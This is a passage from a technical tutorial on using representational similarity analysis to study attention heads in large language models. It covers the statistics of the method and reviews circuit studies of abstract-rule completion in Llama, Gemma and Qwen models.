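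Averaging also leaves far fewer comparisons, since 200 prompts make 19,900 pairs and 8 averaged patterns make only 28. Averaging can even remove the difference the prompts were meant to reveal. If a head represents antonyms differently in each format, averaging over formats merges these representations into one antonym vector that later steps can't separate.

Researchers can also average the matrices of several heads. For their main plots, Yang and colleagues combined the matrices of all significant heads of one kind, giving more weight to heads with larger patching effects. Averaging improves the match because it reduces noise. In a simulation in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), the average matrix of 12 simulated subjects resembled the true matrix more closely than a single subject's did. The score of an averaged matrix therefore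 describes a group of heads, and can be higher than the score of any head in it.

### Step 4: Decide whether to centre the vectors

The vectors from one head often share a large component, which raises the cosine similarity between every pair. In one of Yang and colleagues' plots of queries, the similarity scale runs only from 0.8 to 1. Centring removes the shared component by subtracting the average vector over all prompts from each vector.

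In the first worked example, centring changes the six similarities from 0.89, 0.44, 0.11, 0.44, 0.00 and 0.89 to 0.73, −0.94, −0.85, −0.79, −0.96 and 0.83. The score for "same word" rises from 0.88 to more than 0.99, and the score for "same place" falls from −0.50 to −0.56. Centring doesn't change the scores if all the vectors have the same length and the common component is perpendicular to the differences between them.

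A disadvantage of centring is that the average depends on the prompt set, so adding prompts changes the similarities between the old ones. Centred vectors also sum to zero, which forces some cosines to be negative. If the outputs form two tight groups of equal size, the groups point in nearly opposite directions after centring, whatever the head encodes. A centred cosine of −0.9 therefore doesn't mean that two outputs carry opposite information.

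Opiełka and colleagues and Pinier and colleagues describe no centring of the head outputs. It takes little extra work to report the scores both ways, and a finding that depends on this choice deserves less confidence. (Centred kernel alignment, a measure for comparing two sets of activations, includes centring in its definition.)

### Step 5: Choose a similarity measure

Nili and colleagues list correlation distance, Euclidean distance and Mahalanobis distance as popular measures in brain research. Studies of attention heads mostly use the cosine.

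The correlation between two vectors is their cosine after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. For (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2), the cosine is 0.89 but the correlation is −0.5. The gap is usually much smaller for vectors of 128 numbers that average close to zero. Cosine is still the better default because it doesn't change when the head's axes are rotated. Correlation depends on the mean of the head's numbers, which does change under rotation and has no particular meaning in the model.

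Cosine similarity ignores vector length but Euclidean distance doesn't, so the vectors (2, 2, 1) and (4, 4, 2) have a cosine of 1 but are 3 apart. This matters for heads that, on some prompts, attend to a default token with a value close to zero. Their outputs on those prompts are tiny and barely affect the residual stream, but cosine similarity gives the direction of these outputs as much weight as any other. Euclidean distance is better for testing the hypothesis that a head writes strongly on some prompts and hardly at all on others. If all vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos$, so the two measures rank the pairs identically.

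Mahalanobis distance first rescales the space so that noise is equal in every direction. A language model has almost no measurement noise, so a researcher would have to treat the variation among prompts of the same condition as noise. The rescaling can keep a few high-variance features from dominating the similarities.

Low numerical precision can create many artificial ties between similarities. Yang and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16, as did Wessel. Values in this compact number format are about 0.004 apart just below 1, so cosines between 0.8 and 1 can take only about 50 different values if stored in it. Converting the vectors to 32-bit numbers before computing similarities avoids this.

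### Step 6: Correlate the two matrices

The score uses only the entries below each matrix's diagonal. Including the diagonal would add a meaningless perfect match for every prompt. In the worked example, it would raise the score for "same place" from −0.50 to 0.21.

Spearman's correlation replaces the values in each list with their ranks, giving tied values their average rank, and then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because a hypothesis usually predicts which pairs should be more similar but not by how much. A yes/no prediction still has just two values after ranking, so only the ranking of the measured similarities affects the score. Ranking them makes the score less sensitive to a few extreme similarities.

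### Step 7: Allow for the ceiling

A head can represent every "same" pair as more similar than every other pair and still get a Spearman score below 1 on a yes/no prediction. The prediction ties all the "same" pairs with each other and all the other pairs with each other, but measured similarities are nearly always distinct, so the ranks can't match exactly.

To find the highest possible score, let $p$ be the share of pairs predicted to be the same, and spread the measured ranks evenly from 0 to 1. They then have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$. For a perfect head, the "same" pairs fill the top share $p$ of the ranks, with an average of $1 - p/2$. The other pairs average $(1-p)/2$, so the difference is always 1/2. The covariance between a yes/no variable and the ranks is $p(1-p)$ times this difference, and the standard deviation of the yes/no variable is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Therefore

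$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{p(1-p)\cdot \tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}}} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The ceiling is highest, at 0.87, when half of the pairs are predicted to be the same. For the designs described earlier it comes to:

| Hypothesis | Share of "same" pairs | Spearman ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Same variable, 160 prompts | 0.497 | 0.87 |
| Same token, 160 prompts | 0.0063 | 0.14 |
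| Same concept, 7 × 150 prompts | 0.142 | 0.60 |
| Same question type, 1,050 prompts | 0.555 | 0.86 |
| Same pattern, 8 × 150 prompts | 0.124 | 0.57 |

A Spearman score of 0.13 would therefore be almost perfect for the token hypothesis but poor for the variable hypothesis. Raw scores are comparable between heads for a single hypothesis, but not between hypotheses with different shares of "same" pairs.

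One remedy is to divide the score by its ceiling. The result has a simple interpretation. Let $a$ be the chance that a randomly chosen "same" pair is more similar than a randomly chosen "different" pair. If the measured similarities have no ties, then

$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,(2a - 1)$$

Dividing a head's score by the ceiling gives $2a - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect head and 0 for an irrelevant one. Suppose a head scores 0.45 for both concept and question type. If the scaled scores are 0.74 for concept and 0.52 for question type, the corresponding chances $a$ are 87% and 76%. The head therefore separates concepts more reliably than question types, although the raw scores are equal.

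Scaling also helps assess whether a score could come from a hypothetical head that represents each concept separately in every format. Its ideal score of 0.54 for seven concepts in three formats assumed only two distinct similarity values. If the similarities have no ties and all the pairs it doesn't match fall in random order, its Spearman score is about 0.20, or a third of the ceiling. A concept score well above 0.20 is therefore hard to explain with such a head.

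Pearson's correlation can reach 1 on a yes/no prediction, but it too depends on $p$. If the "same" pairs are on average $\delta$ standard deviations more similar than the others, and both groups vary equally around their averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1 + \delta^2 p(1-p)}}$$

In Yang and colleagues' results, the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer scored 0.35 for the token hypothesis, and the outputs of the heads that predict the next variable scored 0.69 for the variable hypothesis. On these assumptions, a score of 0.35 corresponds to a difference of 4.7 standard deviations and 0.69 to only 1.9, so the lower score indicates a clearer separation.

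### Comparing yes/no and graded hypotheses

Another problem is that Spearman's correlation can favour a hypothesis that makes only yes/no predictions over one that predicts many degrees of similarity, because it doesn't penalise predictions for leaving pairs tied.

Noise can make a true hypothesis score lower than a cruder one. Suppose a true hypothesis predicts the exact order of eight prompt pairs by similarity. The measured similarities put the correct four pairs in the top half, but noise reverses two of the six comparisons within each half. The true hypothesis then gets a Spearman score of 0.86, while a cruder one that predicts only which pairs belong in the top half gets 0.87.

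For such comparisons, Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's tau-a. It is the number of pairs of matrix entries that the hypothesis orders correctly, minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. Pairs that the hypothesis predicts to be tied count as neither correct nor wrong. The example has 28 pairs. The true hypothesis orders 24 correctly and 4 wrongly, for a tau-a of 0.71, while the cruder one orders 16 correctly and leaves 12 tied, for 0.57. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* applies this measure to human and monkey brain data, where the candidate explanations include both category matrices and the more detailed matrices of vision models.

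Tau-a doesn't make the scores of two yes/no hypotheses comparable, though. Its maximum is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.50 for the variable matrix and 0.012 for the token matrix, so the scores still need scaling. Tau-a is also generally much slower to compute than Spearman's correlation.

### Noise ceilings

The limits above depend on the form of the prediction. Neuroscientists also estimate a noise ceiling, the score the true hypothesis could be expected to reach given the noise in the recordings. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of action-related features underlying action recognition* describes the usual method. The lower bound is the average correlation between each participant's matrix and the mean matrix of the other participants. The upper bound is calculated the same way, but the mean includes that participant.

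Studies don't always correct their scores with this ceiling. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* plots the lower bound beside the scores instead of dividing by it, and *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* uses it only as a descriptive benchmark.

For an attention head, the main source of noise is the choice of prompts, since rerunning a prompt gives essentially the same output. When a matrix has one row per condition, a researcher can estimate this noise by building one matrix from half of the prompts in each condition and another from the rest. If the two matrices correlate at 0.64 and their errors are independent, the true matrix would correlate at about 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with either of them. A hypothesis matrix that correlates at 0.75 with either half would then leave little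 to explain, because even the true matrix would reach only about 0.8.

Comparisons with people still involve measurement noise. Pinier and colleagues used a single group-average matrix for their brain scores, giving more weight to participants with more usable data. They suggest testing held-out participants and other ways of building the matrix.

### Step 8: Separate overlapping hypotheses

When two predicted matrices are correlated, partial correlation estimates how well one hypothesis fits after removing what the other can explain. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the head's scores on the two hypotheses and $r_{12}$ for the correlation between the predictions, it is

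$$r_{1\cdot 2} = \frac{r_1 - r_2\, r_{12}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_2^2)(1 - r_{12}^2)}}$$

In the first worked example, the head scored 0.88 for the word and −0.50 for the place, and the two predictions correlate at −0.5. The partial correlations are 0.84 for the word and −0.14 for the place, so most of the negative score for the place was a side effect of the good fit to the word.

With more than two hypotheses, it is easier to use regression, which estimates the contribution of each predicted matrix while holding the others fixed. Regression can also test for concepts that a head represents separately in each format. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if prompts $i$ and $j$ share a concept, let $F_{ij}$ be 1 if they share a format, and fit

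$$S_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_{ij} + \beta_2 F_{ij} + \beta_3 C_{ij}F_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\beta_1$ measures how much a shared concept raises the similarity of prompts in different formats, and $\beta_3$ measures the additional effect when the formats match. Suppose that within one format, a head's average similarity is 0.8 for two antonym prompts and 0.5 for an antonym prompt and a plural prompt. Across formats, it is 0.3 whether or not the concepts match. Then $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 0.3$, so the head distinguishes concepts only within a format.

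### Step 9: Test the score by shuffling prompts

Pairs of prompts aren't independent observations. In a set of 160 prompts, a single unusual output affects 159 of the 12,720 similarities. A standard significance test would treat the pairs as independent, so even a score of 0.02 would be significant at the 5% level.

A permutation test avoids this by shuffling prompts instead of pairs, a method Nili and colleagues call stimulus-label randomisation. The researcher assigns the labels to the prompts at random, rebuilds the predicted matrix so that its rows and columns move together, and recomputes the score. After 4,999 shuffles, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, all divided by 5,000. Shuffling individual cells of the matrix would again ignore the dependence between pairs.

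The shuffle should also preserve any structure that the hypothesis isn't about. A test for concepts should swap concept labels only between prompts of the same format. Otherwise, concept labels would correlate with format by chance in some shuffles, and a head that responds strongly to format would produce misleading comparison scores.

In the four-prompt sets from the abstract-rule task, prompts 1 and 2 can produce similar outputs just because their finished examples are identical. A suitable shuffle therefore swaps the labels A and B for a whole token set at a time. Prompts 1 and 2 then always share a label, so their similarity contributes equally to the real and shuffled scores, and only a pattern that holds across token sets can produce a low p-value.

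A researcher can use a bootstrap to put an interval around a score or to test whether one hypothesis fits better than another, by repeatedly drawing prompts at random with replacement and recomputing the scores. If the middle 95% of the differences between two scores excludes zero, one hypothesis fits reliably better. Nili and colleagues used this method to compare hypotheses on brain data from only four people. When prompts come in sets, the bootstrap should draw whole sets. It should also leave out pairs of two copies of the same prompt, because their similarity is always 1.

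Resampling prompts supports conclusions about new prompts, but not about other models. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when generalizing to new subjects. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, extend cross-validation to both subjects and conditions to guard against overfitting to either. For transformers, the nearest equivalent of a new subject is a separately trained model. Pinier and colleagues resampled their 17 models to get intervals for their ablation results, but warn that related models aren't independent samples.

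### Step 10: Correct for the number of heads

Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads. If none of them encoded the information in question, a test at the 5% level would still pick out 256 on average. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each head needs a p-value below about 0.00001. A permutation test would need more than 100,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

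A more efficient method is to apply each shuffle to all heads at once and record only the highest score. The threshold is the value that the highest score exceeds in 5% of shuffles. If no head encodes the information, there is about a 5% chance that any head will pass. Because every head undergoes the same shuffles, the method also accounts for heads that behave alike. Yang and colleagues set the threshold for their patching scores this way, using 5,000 random permutations.

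Some corrections from brain research don't transfer to attention heads. The action recognition study mentioned above looked for clusters of neighbouring time points with high scores, because a real effect should last longer than a chance one. Heads in a layer have no such neighbours because their numbering is arbitrary, so head 12 is no closer to head 13 than to head 40.

With 1,050 prompts, even a very small score can pass the significance threshold, so the scaled score should accompany the p-value. Picking the highest-scoring heads also creates bias, since some of the best scores among 5,120 will be partly due to luck. A researcher can correct for this by choosing heads on one set of prompts and reporting their scores on another.

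### The procedure in pseudocode

The code below uses cosine similarity, Spearman's correlation and outputs taken before the projection. `P` is the predicted matrix and `p` is its share of "same" pairs.

```
for each prompt:
    run the model
    save the output of every head at the chosen position

for each head:
    V = saved outputs, one row per prompt, as 32-bit numbers
    optional: subtract the average row from every row
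    scale each row to length 1
    S = V multiplied by its transpose
    R = ranks of the lower triangle of S, without the diagonal
    score  = correlation of R with the lower triangle of P
    scaled = score / sqrt(3 * p * (1 - p))

repeat 5,000 times:
    shuffle the labels within their groups
    Q = P with rows and columns in the shuffled order
    for each head: correlate R with the lower triangle of Q
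    save the highest correlation

threshold = value exceeded by 5% of the saved correlations
```

Shuffling changes the predicted matrix but not the measured one, so the program needs to compute the ranks only once. With 1,050 prompts and 5,120 heads, there are about 2.8 billion ranks, which take up 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. If that is too much memory, the program can process one layer at a time, as long as it repeats the same shuffles for each layer and keeps the highest score from each shuffle.

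## Describing heads found by patching: a circuit for abstract rules

Yang and colleagues first used patching to find the attention heads that help Llama-3.1 70B complete abstract patterns, then used RSA to describe what those heads encode. Each prompt, as described earlier, contains two finished examples of ABA or ABB and an unfinished third, which the model completes correctly 95% of the time.

### Three proposed kinds of head

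Take the prompt "sun pen sun, jar oak jar, map tie". It follows ABA, so the answer is "map". Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds this answer in three steps:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads act at the third item of each finished example. At the second "sun", such a head's query matches the key of the first "sun". The value it reads there holds a position (first in the example) instead of a word, so the head writes that the current item is variable A.
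2. In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads act at the final caret, where the model has to answer. They attend to the third items, read the variable A there, and write that A comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads also act at the final caret. They use the predicted variable as a query, find the item of the unfinished example that is A, and copy the word "map".

The first step resembles the Abstractor, an earlier network design in which the attention values are learned vectors that don't depend on the input tokens. The third step works only if the model has already marked "map" as A and "tie" as B. Yang and colleagues assume the model does this by adding a vector for the variable to the residual stream at each word, as earlier research found for names and their attributes.

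### Two patching conditions

To find these heads, the researchers needed pairs of prompts that differ in the variable but not in the answer, and other pairs that differ in the answer but not in the variable. The four prompts described earlier supply both. In each case, the model runs on "sun pen sun, jar oak jar, map tie" while one head receives its output from a run on a different prompt:

| Heads sought | Prompt that supplies the patch | Position | Expected change |
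|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | pen sun sun, oak jar jar, tie map | third item of each finished example | variable A becomes B |
| Symbolic induction | pen sun sun, oak jar jar, tie map | final caret | next variable A becomes B |
| Retrieval | sun pen sun, jar oak jar, tie map | final caret | "map" becomes "tie" |

If the patch works, the model's preference should shift from "map" to "tie" in all three cases. In the first two rows, which Yang and colleagues call the abstract condition, the other prompt follows ABB but its answer is also "map". A head that carries only the answer would have the same content in both runs, so patching it should have no effect. In the last row, the token condition, both prompts follow ABA, so patching a head that carries only the next variable should have no effect.

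### The causal mediation score

The effect of a patch is measured in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before the softmax. Let $c_1$ be the original prompt and $c_1^*$ the same prompt with the patch. Let $y$ be the original answer ("map"), $y^*$ the answer expected after a successful patch ("tie"), and $f(c)[y]$ the logit of $y$ for prompt $c$. The causal mediation score is

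$$s = \big(f(c_1^*)[y^*] - f(c_1^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c_1)[y^*] - f(c_1)[y]\big)$$

Suppose "map" has a logit of 14 and "tie" a logit of 9, so the difference ("tie" minus "map") is −5. If the patch changes the logits to 13.8 and 9.3, the difference becomes −4.5 and the score is 0.5. The patch has raised the odds of "tie" against "map" by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, but the model still answers "map".

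The real scores of single heads were about this size, with the highest at roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. So a head can count as part of the circuit even if it can't change the answer by itself.

Yang and colleagues patched each head's output before the output projection and averaged the scores over 200 prompts, half for each rule. To test significance, they randomly swapped the patched and unpatched logit differences within each prompt and set the threshold from the highest score in each shuffle, as described earlier. This tests whether a head's effect is above zero, so a head with a small effect can pass.

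Few heads survived, the three sets hardly overlapped, and they appeared in the predicted order. Their attention patterns also fitted the proposal. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB, symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the third items, and retrieval heads attended to whichever item of the unfinished example was the answer. The patterns of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were sharper in the second finished example than in the first.

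### What the similarity matrices show

Patching and attention patterns locate the heads, but the proposal also makes claims about content. For example, a retrieval head should have a variable in its query and a word in its value. To test these claims, Yang and colleagues compared the heads' similarity matrices with the "same variable" and "same token" predictions, using Pearson's correlation:

| Heads | Vector | Same variable | Same token |
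|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | queries | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| | keys | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| | values | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| | outputs | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | values | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| | outputs | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | queries | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| | keys | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| | values | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| | outputs | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The retrieval heads fit the proposal best. Their queries match the variable prediction and their values match the token prediction, as they should if the heads use a variable to look up a word. These matches can't be seen in an attention pattern.

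The researchers used the length-four rules described earlier to analyze the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads. Position within the example scored 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys, while the preceding variable scored 0.33 and 0.29. An ordinary induction head matches on the preceding token, so symbolic induction heads don't simply apply the same mechanism to variables instead of tokens.

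The symbol abstraction heads are harder to interpret. Their values scored 0.67 for the variable, but this score can't distinguish the variable from position at the first two items. Their queries should hold the current token, but they scored only slightly higher for the token than for the variable. These scores understate the difference because so few pairs share a token. By the earlier formula for Pearson scores, a shared token raises the similarity of two queries by 3.3 standard deviations, while a shared variable raises it by only 0.6.

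### The leftover token information

The outputs of both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads mostly match the variable prediction. However, Yang and colleagues also saw diagonal bands in the plotted matrices, which show high similarity between prompts built from the same tokens. They conclude that the outputs keep some information about the tokens.

At the third item, part of this similarity is unavoidable because some prompts in a set are identical up to that point, but this explains only a little of the token score. A hypothetical head might encode only the variable, with an average similarity of 0.7 for the same variable and 0.5 for different ones, and a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The identical pairs would give it a token score of about 0.06, while the symbol abstraction heads scored 0.24.

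The token score of 0.03 for symbolic induction heads understates how much token information they carry. At the final caret, any two prompts in a set that share an answer differ in the next variable, so a head with a variable score of 0.69 and no token information should have a token score of about −0.05. Controlling for the variable with partial correlation raises the token score to 0.12.

The two scores imply that prompts with the same answer but different variables are much more alike than other prompts with different variables. Their average similarity is about three quarters of the way from the average for those other prompts to the average for prompts with the same variable. The token score stays low because there are so few such pairs. The extra similarity needn't come from the answer itself, since the prompts in a set also share all the words in their finished examples.

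### A decoder tested on new tokens

An output could contain token information and still represent the variable in a way that doesn't depend on the tokens. Suppose a head's output has three numbers, the first for the variable and the other two for the token set:

- variable A, first token set: (1, 3, 0)
- variable B, first token set: (−1, 3, 0)
- variable A, second token set: (1, 0, 3)
- variable B, second token set: (−1, 0, 3)

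The first number in each output identifies the variable every time, whatever the tokens. Yet the RSA score for the variable is −0.31, which suggests that the head doesn't encode it. The score is negative because two outputs from the same token set have a cosine of 0.8 even though their variables differ, while two outputs with the same variable from different sets have a cosine of only 0.1.

Yang and colleagues tested for such a component with a linear decoder, which predicts A or B from a weighted sum of the numbers in the heads' outputs. For each rule, they trained it on 200 prompts, used 100 for validation and tested it on another 200 with entirely different tokens. It was correct 98.63% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.10% for symbolic induction heads, where guessing would give 50%.

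The RSA score reflects how much of the overall similarity between outputs follows the variable, while the decoder tests whether some part of the output carries the variable in the same form for new tokens. A decoder can succeed with a component that the rest of the model ignores, so its accuracy doesn't show how the model uses the output.

### What the selection leaves open

Yang and colleagues averaged the matrices of the significant heads, weighted by patching score, so these results describe the selected heads as a group. They can't show whether the thousands of unselected heads have the same similarity structure.

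If most heads in the intermediate layers scored about 0.69 for the variable, a high score would be a property of that part of the network, and only the patching effect would distinguish the selected heads. If the unselected heads scored near zero, the variable would be distinctive of the circuit. The ablation experiments described below already include a suitable comparison group, the heads in the same layers with the lowest patching scores. Running RSA on that group would test this with little extra work.

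Part of the match is also expected from how the heads were selected. In the abstract condition, patching a head can have an effect only if its output differs between an ABA prompt and an ABB prompt with the same tokens. Every selected head therefore distinguishes the two rules within a token set. RSA adds a test of whether the head gives similar outputs for the same variable across sets with different tokens.

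A separate error analysis scored heads individually and averaged the results. On prompts that the model answered correctly, the average score for the variable was 0.52 in symbol abstraction heads and 0.63 in symbolic induction heads, slightly below the 0.56 and 0.69 of the combined matrices. On prompts it got wrong, the averages fell to 0.47 and 0.49, and both drops were statistically significant. The drop was larger in the symbolic induction heads, so many errors may arise when the model predicts the next variable rather than when it labels the examples, although this evidence is only correlational.

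### Ablation and links to known heads

To test whether the model needs these heads, Yang and colleagues removed them one after another, starting with the highest patching scores, and measured the probability of the correct answer on 40 new prompts. For each kind of head, the probability quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, or random heads, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same result. The comparison within layers shows that the damage doesn't come merely from disturbing those layers.

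They also checked whether symbolic induction heads were just ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the prefix-matching score that identifies ordinary induction heads had a correlation of only 0.11 with the causal mediation score for symbolic induction.

The link with function vectors was much stronger. A function vector is the summed output of the heads that most restore the correct answer when the answers in a prompt's examples are shuffled. To find these heads, the researchers replaced one head's output at the final position of a shuffled prompt with its average from intact prompts, then measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. This score correlated with the symbolic induction score at 0.86, and Yang and colleagues conclude that function vector heads and symbolic induction heads are essentially the same set.

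When they made the same replacement at the third item of each example, the result reversed. The function-vector score now correlated at 0.47 with the symbol abstraction score and at only 0.06 with the symbolic induction score. They suggest that symbol abstraction heads compute the information for each example and symbolic induction heads combine it at the end of the prompt. Since most of the 5,120 heads score near zero on every measure, a few strong heads largely determine these correlations. A correlation of 0.86 is therefore good evidence that the strongest heads are the same, but little evidence about the weaker ones.

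### Other models and tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on 12 other models, this time with ten examples in each prompt. All nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, including the original, solved the task almost perfectly and had significant heads of all three kinds in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had significant symbolic induction and retrieval heads, but few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

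However, the detailed similarity results come from one model, Llama-3.1 70B. The conference slides by Yang and colleagues list RSA among the experiments on that model and describe the comparison of 13 models separately. For the other 12 models, the claim that the heads encode variables or tokens is based on which patches changed the answer.

The researchers also patched Llama-3.1 70B on two harder tasks, one with letter strings, such as changing "i j k" to "i j l", and one with pairs of synonyms or antonyms. The three stages appeared in the same order in both tasks, but not always in the same heads. The scores for symbolic induction on synonyms and on antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that pushed the answer towards one relation tended to push against the other. This makes it doubtful that one set of heads handles abstract variables in general. The three stages may be a common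 strategy that the model carries out with different heads for different relations.

### The circuit with few or no examples

Llama-3.1 70B already solves the task with two examples, so the original experiments show the circuit only when it works well. Wessel varied the number of examples from zero to ten in three smaller models, Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Gemma's accuracy rose from 17% on ABA prompts with one example to 93% with four and 99% with ten. On ABB prompts, its accuracy was already 57% with one example.

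The heads with the highest patching scores stayed mostly the same as the number of examples increased, but their effects grew. On ABB prompts, the score of Gemma's strongest symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. In both Gemma and Llama, four of the top five symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five at every number of examples tested. The rankings were less stable in Qwen, where only one head stayed in the top five, although four stayed in the top ten.

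Wessel then tested whether the circuit could work in a prompt with one example if it received stronger signals. For this, she copied head outputs from a run with ten examples into the run with one. As one control, the source prompt followed the same rule but shared no tokens with the target, which tests whether the copied signal depends on particular words. As another, she patched the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The accuracies on ABA prompts were:

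| Patch | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Symbolic induction heads, shared tokens | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Symbolic induction heads, no shared tokens | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| All three kinds, shared tokens | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |

The figures for all three kinds should be read with some caution, because the source and target prompts share their unfinished example, so a retrieval head's output can carry the answer word directly into the target. Patching only the retrieval heads in Gemma raised its accuracy to 67%. The patches with no shared tokens are better evidence for an abstract signal, because the source run doesn't contain the answer word.

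In Llama, changing the tokens made no difference. In Gemma and Qwen, the patch with different tokens gave 69% and 52% of the improvement from shared tokens. Wessel concludes that the signal is largely abstract, with an additional token-specific part in Gemma and Qwen. This is consistent with the mixture that RSA and the decoder found in Llama-3.1 70B. The patching results also show that later components can use the abstract part when the words change. But Wessel ran no similarity analysis, so it is unknown whether the heads' similarity matrices also become clearer as the examples accumulate.

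With no examples, the prompt contains only the unfinished pattern, which doesn't indicate which rule applies. Patching seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads from a ten-example ABA run into this prompt raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 1% to 56%. Patching from an ABB run made Gemma follow ABB on the same prompt. Wessel argues that examples mainly strengthen signals in a circuit the model has already learned.

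An experiment with function vectors supports this view. Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 significant heads over correct runs with ten examples, summed them after the output projection, and added the result to the residual stream in layer 12 of a run with no examples. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%. Ablating the symbolic induction heads reduced it to 65%, and ablating the retrieval heads reduced it to 13%. On ABB, ablating the symbolic induction heads didn't reduce accuracy.

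The vector can therefore replace much of what the symbolic induction heads normally provide, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to find the word. However, the vector isn't purely the output of the symbolic induction heads, because the 29 heads include all three kinds. Wessel also multiplied the vector by 25, and without this scaling it raised accuracy on ABA to only 2%. A random vector of the same length as the enlarged one reduced accuracy to 0%, so the effect does depend on the vector's direction.

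### Does abstraction happen in the middle layers?

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that abstraction happens mainly in the middle layers, which seems to conflict with symbol abstraction heads being in early layers. They studied five models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with Qwen3-8B as the main case.

Their method is closely related to RSA. They wrote sequences for six rules in two vocabularies with no words in common, so "cat dog dog cat" in one corresponds to "oil pig pig oil" in the other. For each layer, they built one similarity matrix per vocabulary from the residual stream at the last position and compared the two with centred kernel alignment. If a layer organises its representations by rule, the two matrices should be similar even though the words differ.

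The alignment was highest in the middle layers. In roughly the same layers, a linear classifier trained on one vocabulary was best at recognising rules in the other, and a second classifier was worse at identifying the last visible word. Zhang and colleagues trained both classifiers on what each layer adds to the residual stream, to reduce the influence of information from earlier layers.

Two design details weaken this evidence. In the alignment test, three of the six rules had three items and three had four, so a layer that encoded only sequence length would also show some alignment. The classifiers avoided this problem by using only four-item rules. But the three visible items of the unfinished example narrow the six rules down to two, so a classifier could reach 50% accuracy, against a chance level of 17%, without using the finished examples.

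The results also fit the earlier circuit better than they first appear to. Zhang and colleagues measured the last position, where symbolic induction heads write the next variable in intermediate layers. They didn't measure the third items of the finished examples, where symbol abstraction heads write. The study therefore supports the second stage of the circuit but doesn't test the first. Its measurements also combine each layer's attention heads and perceptron, so they don't show which component produced the abstraction.

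Zhang and colleagues examined individual heads by recording only the length of each head's output while a model solved school mathematics problems. They used the way these lengths varied together to rank heads by how much each seemed to combine information. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the top-ranked heads first reduced accuracy in mathematics faster than removing heads at random. This suggests that the top-ranked heads matter for reasoning, but output length doesn't measure content, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether these heads encode the rules.

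### Training a model on the task from scratch

Li and Webb asked whether a model trained only on this kind of task develops the same circuit. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 Small on prompts with one finished example. Patching identified three heads in an early layer, which attended from the third item to the matching earlier item. The averaged similarity matrix of their outputs, again weighted by patching scores, had clear blocks for the two rules. So these were symbol abstraction heads, which were rare or absent in the original GPT-2 models. Architecture or size alone can't explain that shortage, and the training data seem a more likely explanation.

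The trained models didn't develop symbolic induction or retrieval heads. To see how the models applied the rule, Li and Webb trained a decoder on the residual stream at the final position to predict which of two fixed words was the answer. The training prompts used one rule and the test prompts used the other. A decoder trained on ABA prompts could learn to detect either the answer or the variable A, because the answer is always the A word. Detecting the answer and detecting the variable A give opposite predictions on ABB prompts.

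The decoder always followed the variable in the first five layers and the correct answer from the eighth layer on. Li and Webb interpret this as a gradual rotation, in which the model moves the appropriate word into the part of the residual stream that determines the output. They suspect that the other two kinds of head need training on more varied rules, but haven't tested this.

They also trained multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads. When they replaced the average activation for one variable with the average for the other, these networks switched to the other rule's answer every time, as the transformers did. This kind of intervention can therefore show that a network uses an abstract variable, but finding the attention heads that compute it requires patching individual heads.

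## Selecting heads by similarity: concept vectors and function vectors

In the work on abstract rules, researchers used patching to select attention heads and then RSA to describe them. A researcher can also start with RSA by scoring every head in a model, taking the highest-scoring ones, and then testing what they do. Opiełka and colleagues did this for relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals. They also ranked the same heads by patching, and the two rankings had different heads at the top.

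### Two scores for every head

The experiment used the 1,050 prompts described earlier, which cover seven concepts, each in three formats. It tested four models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

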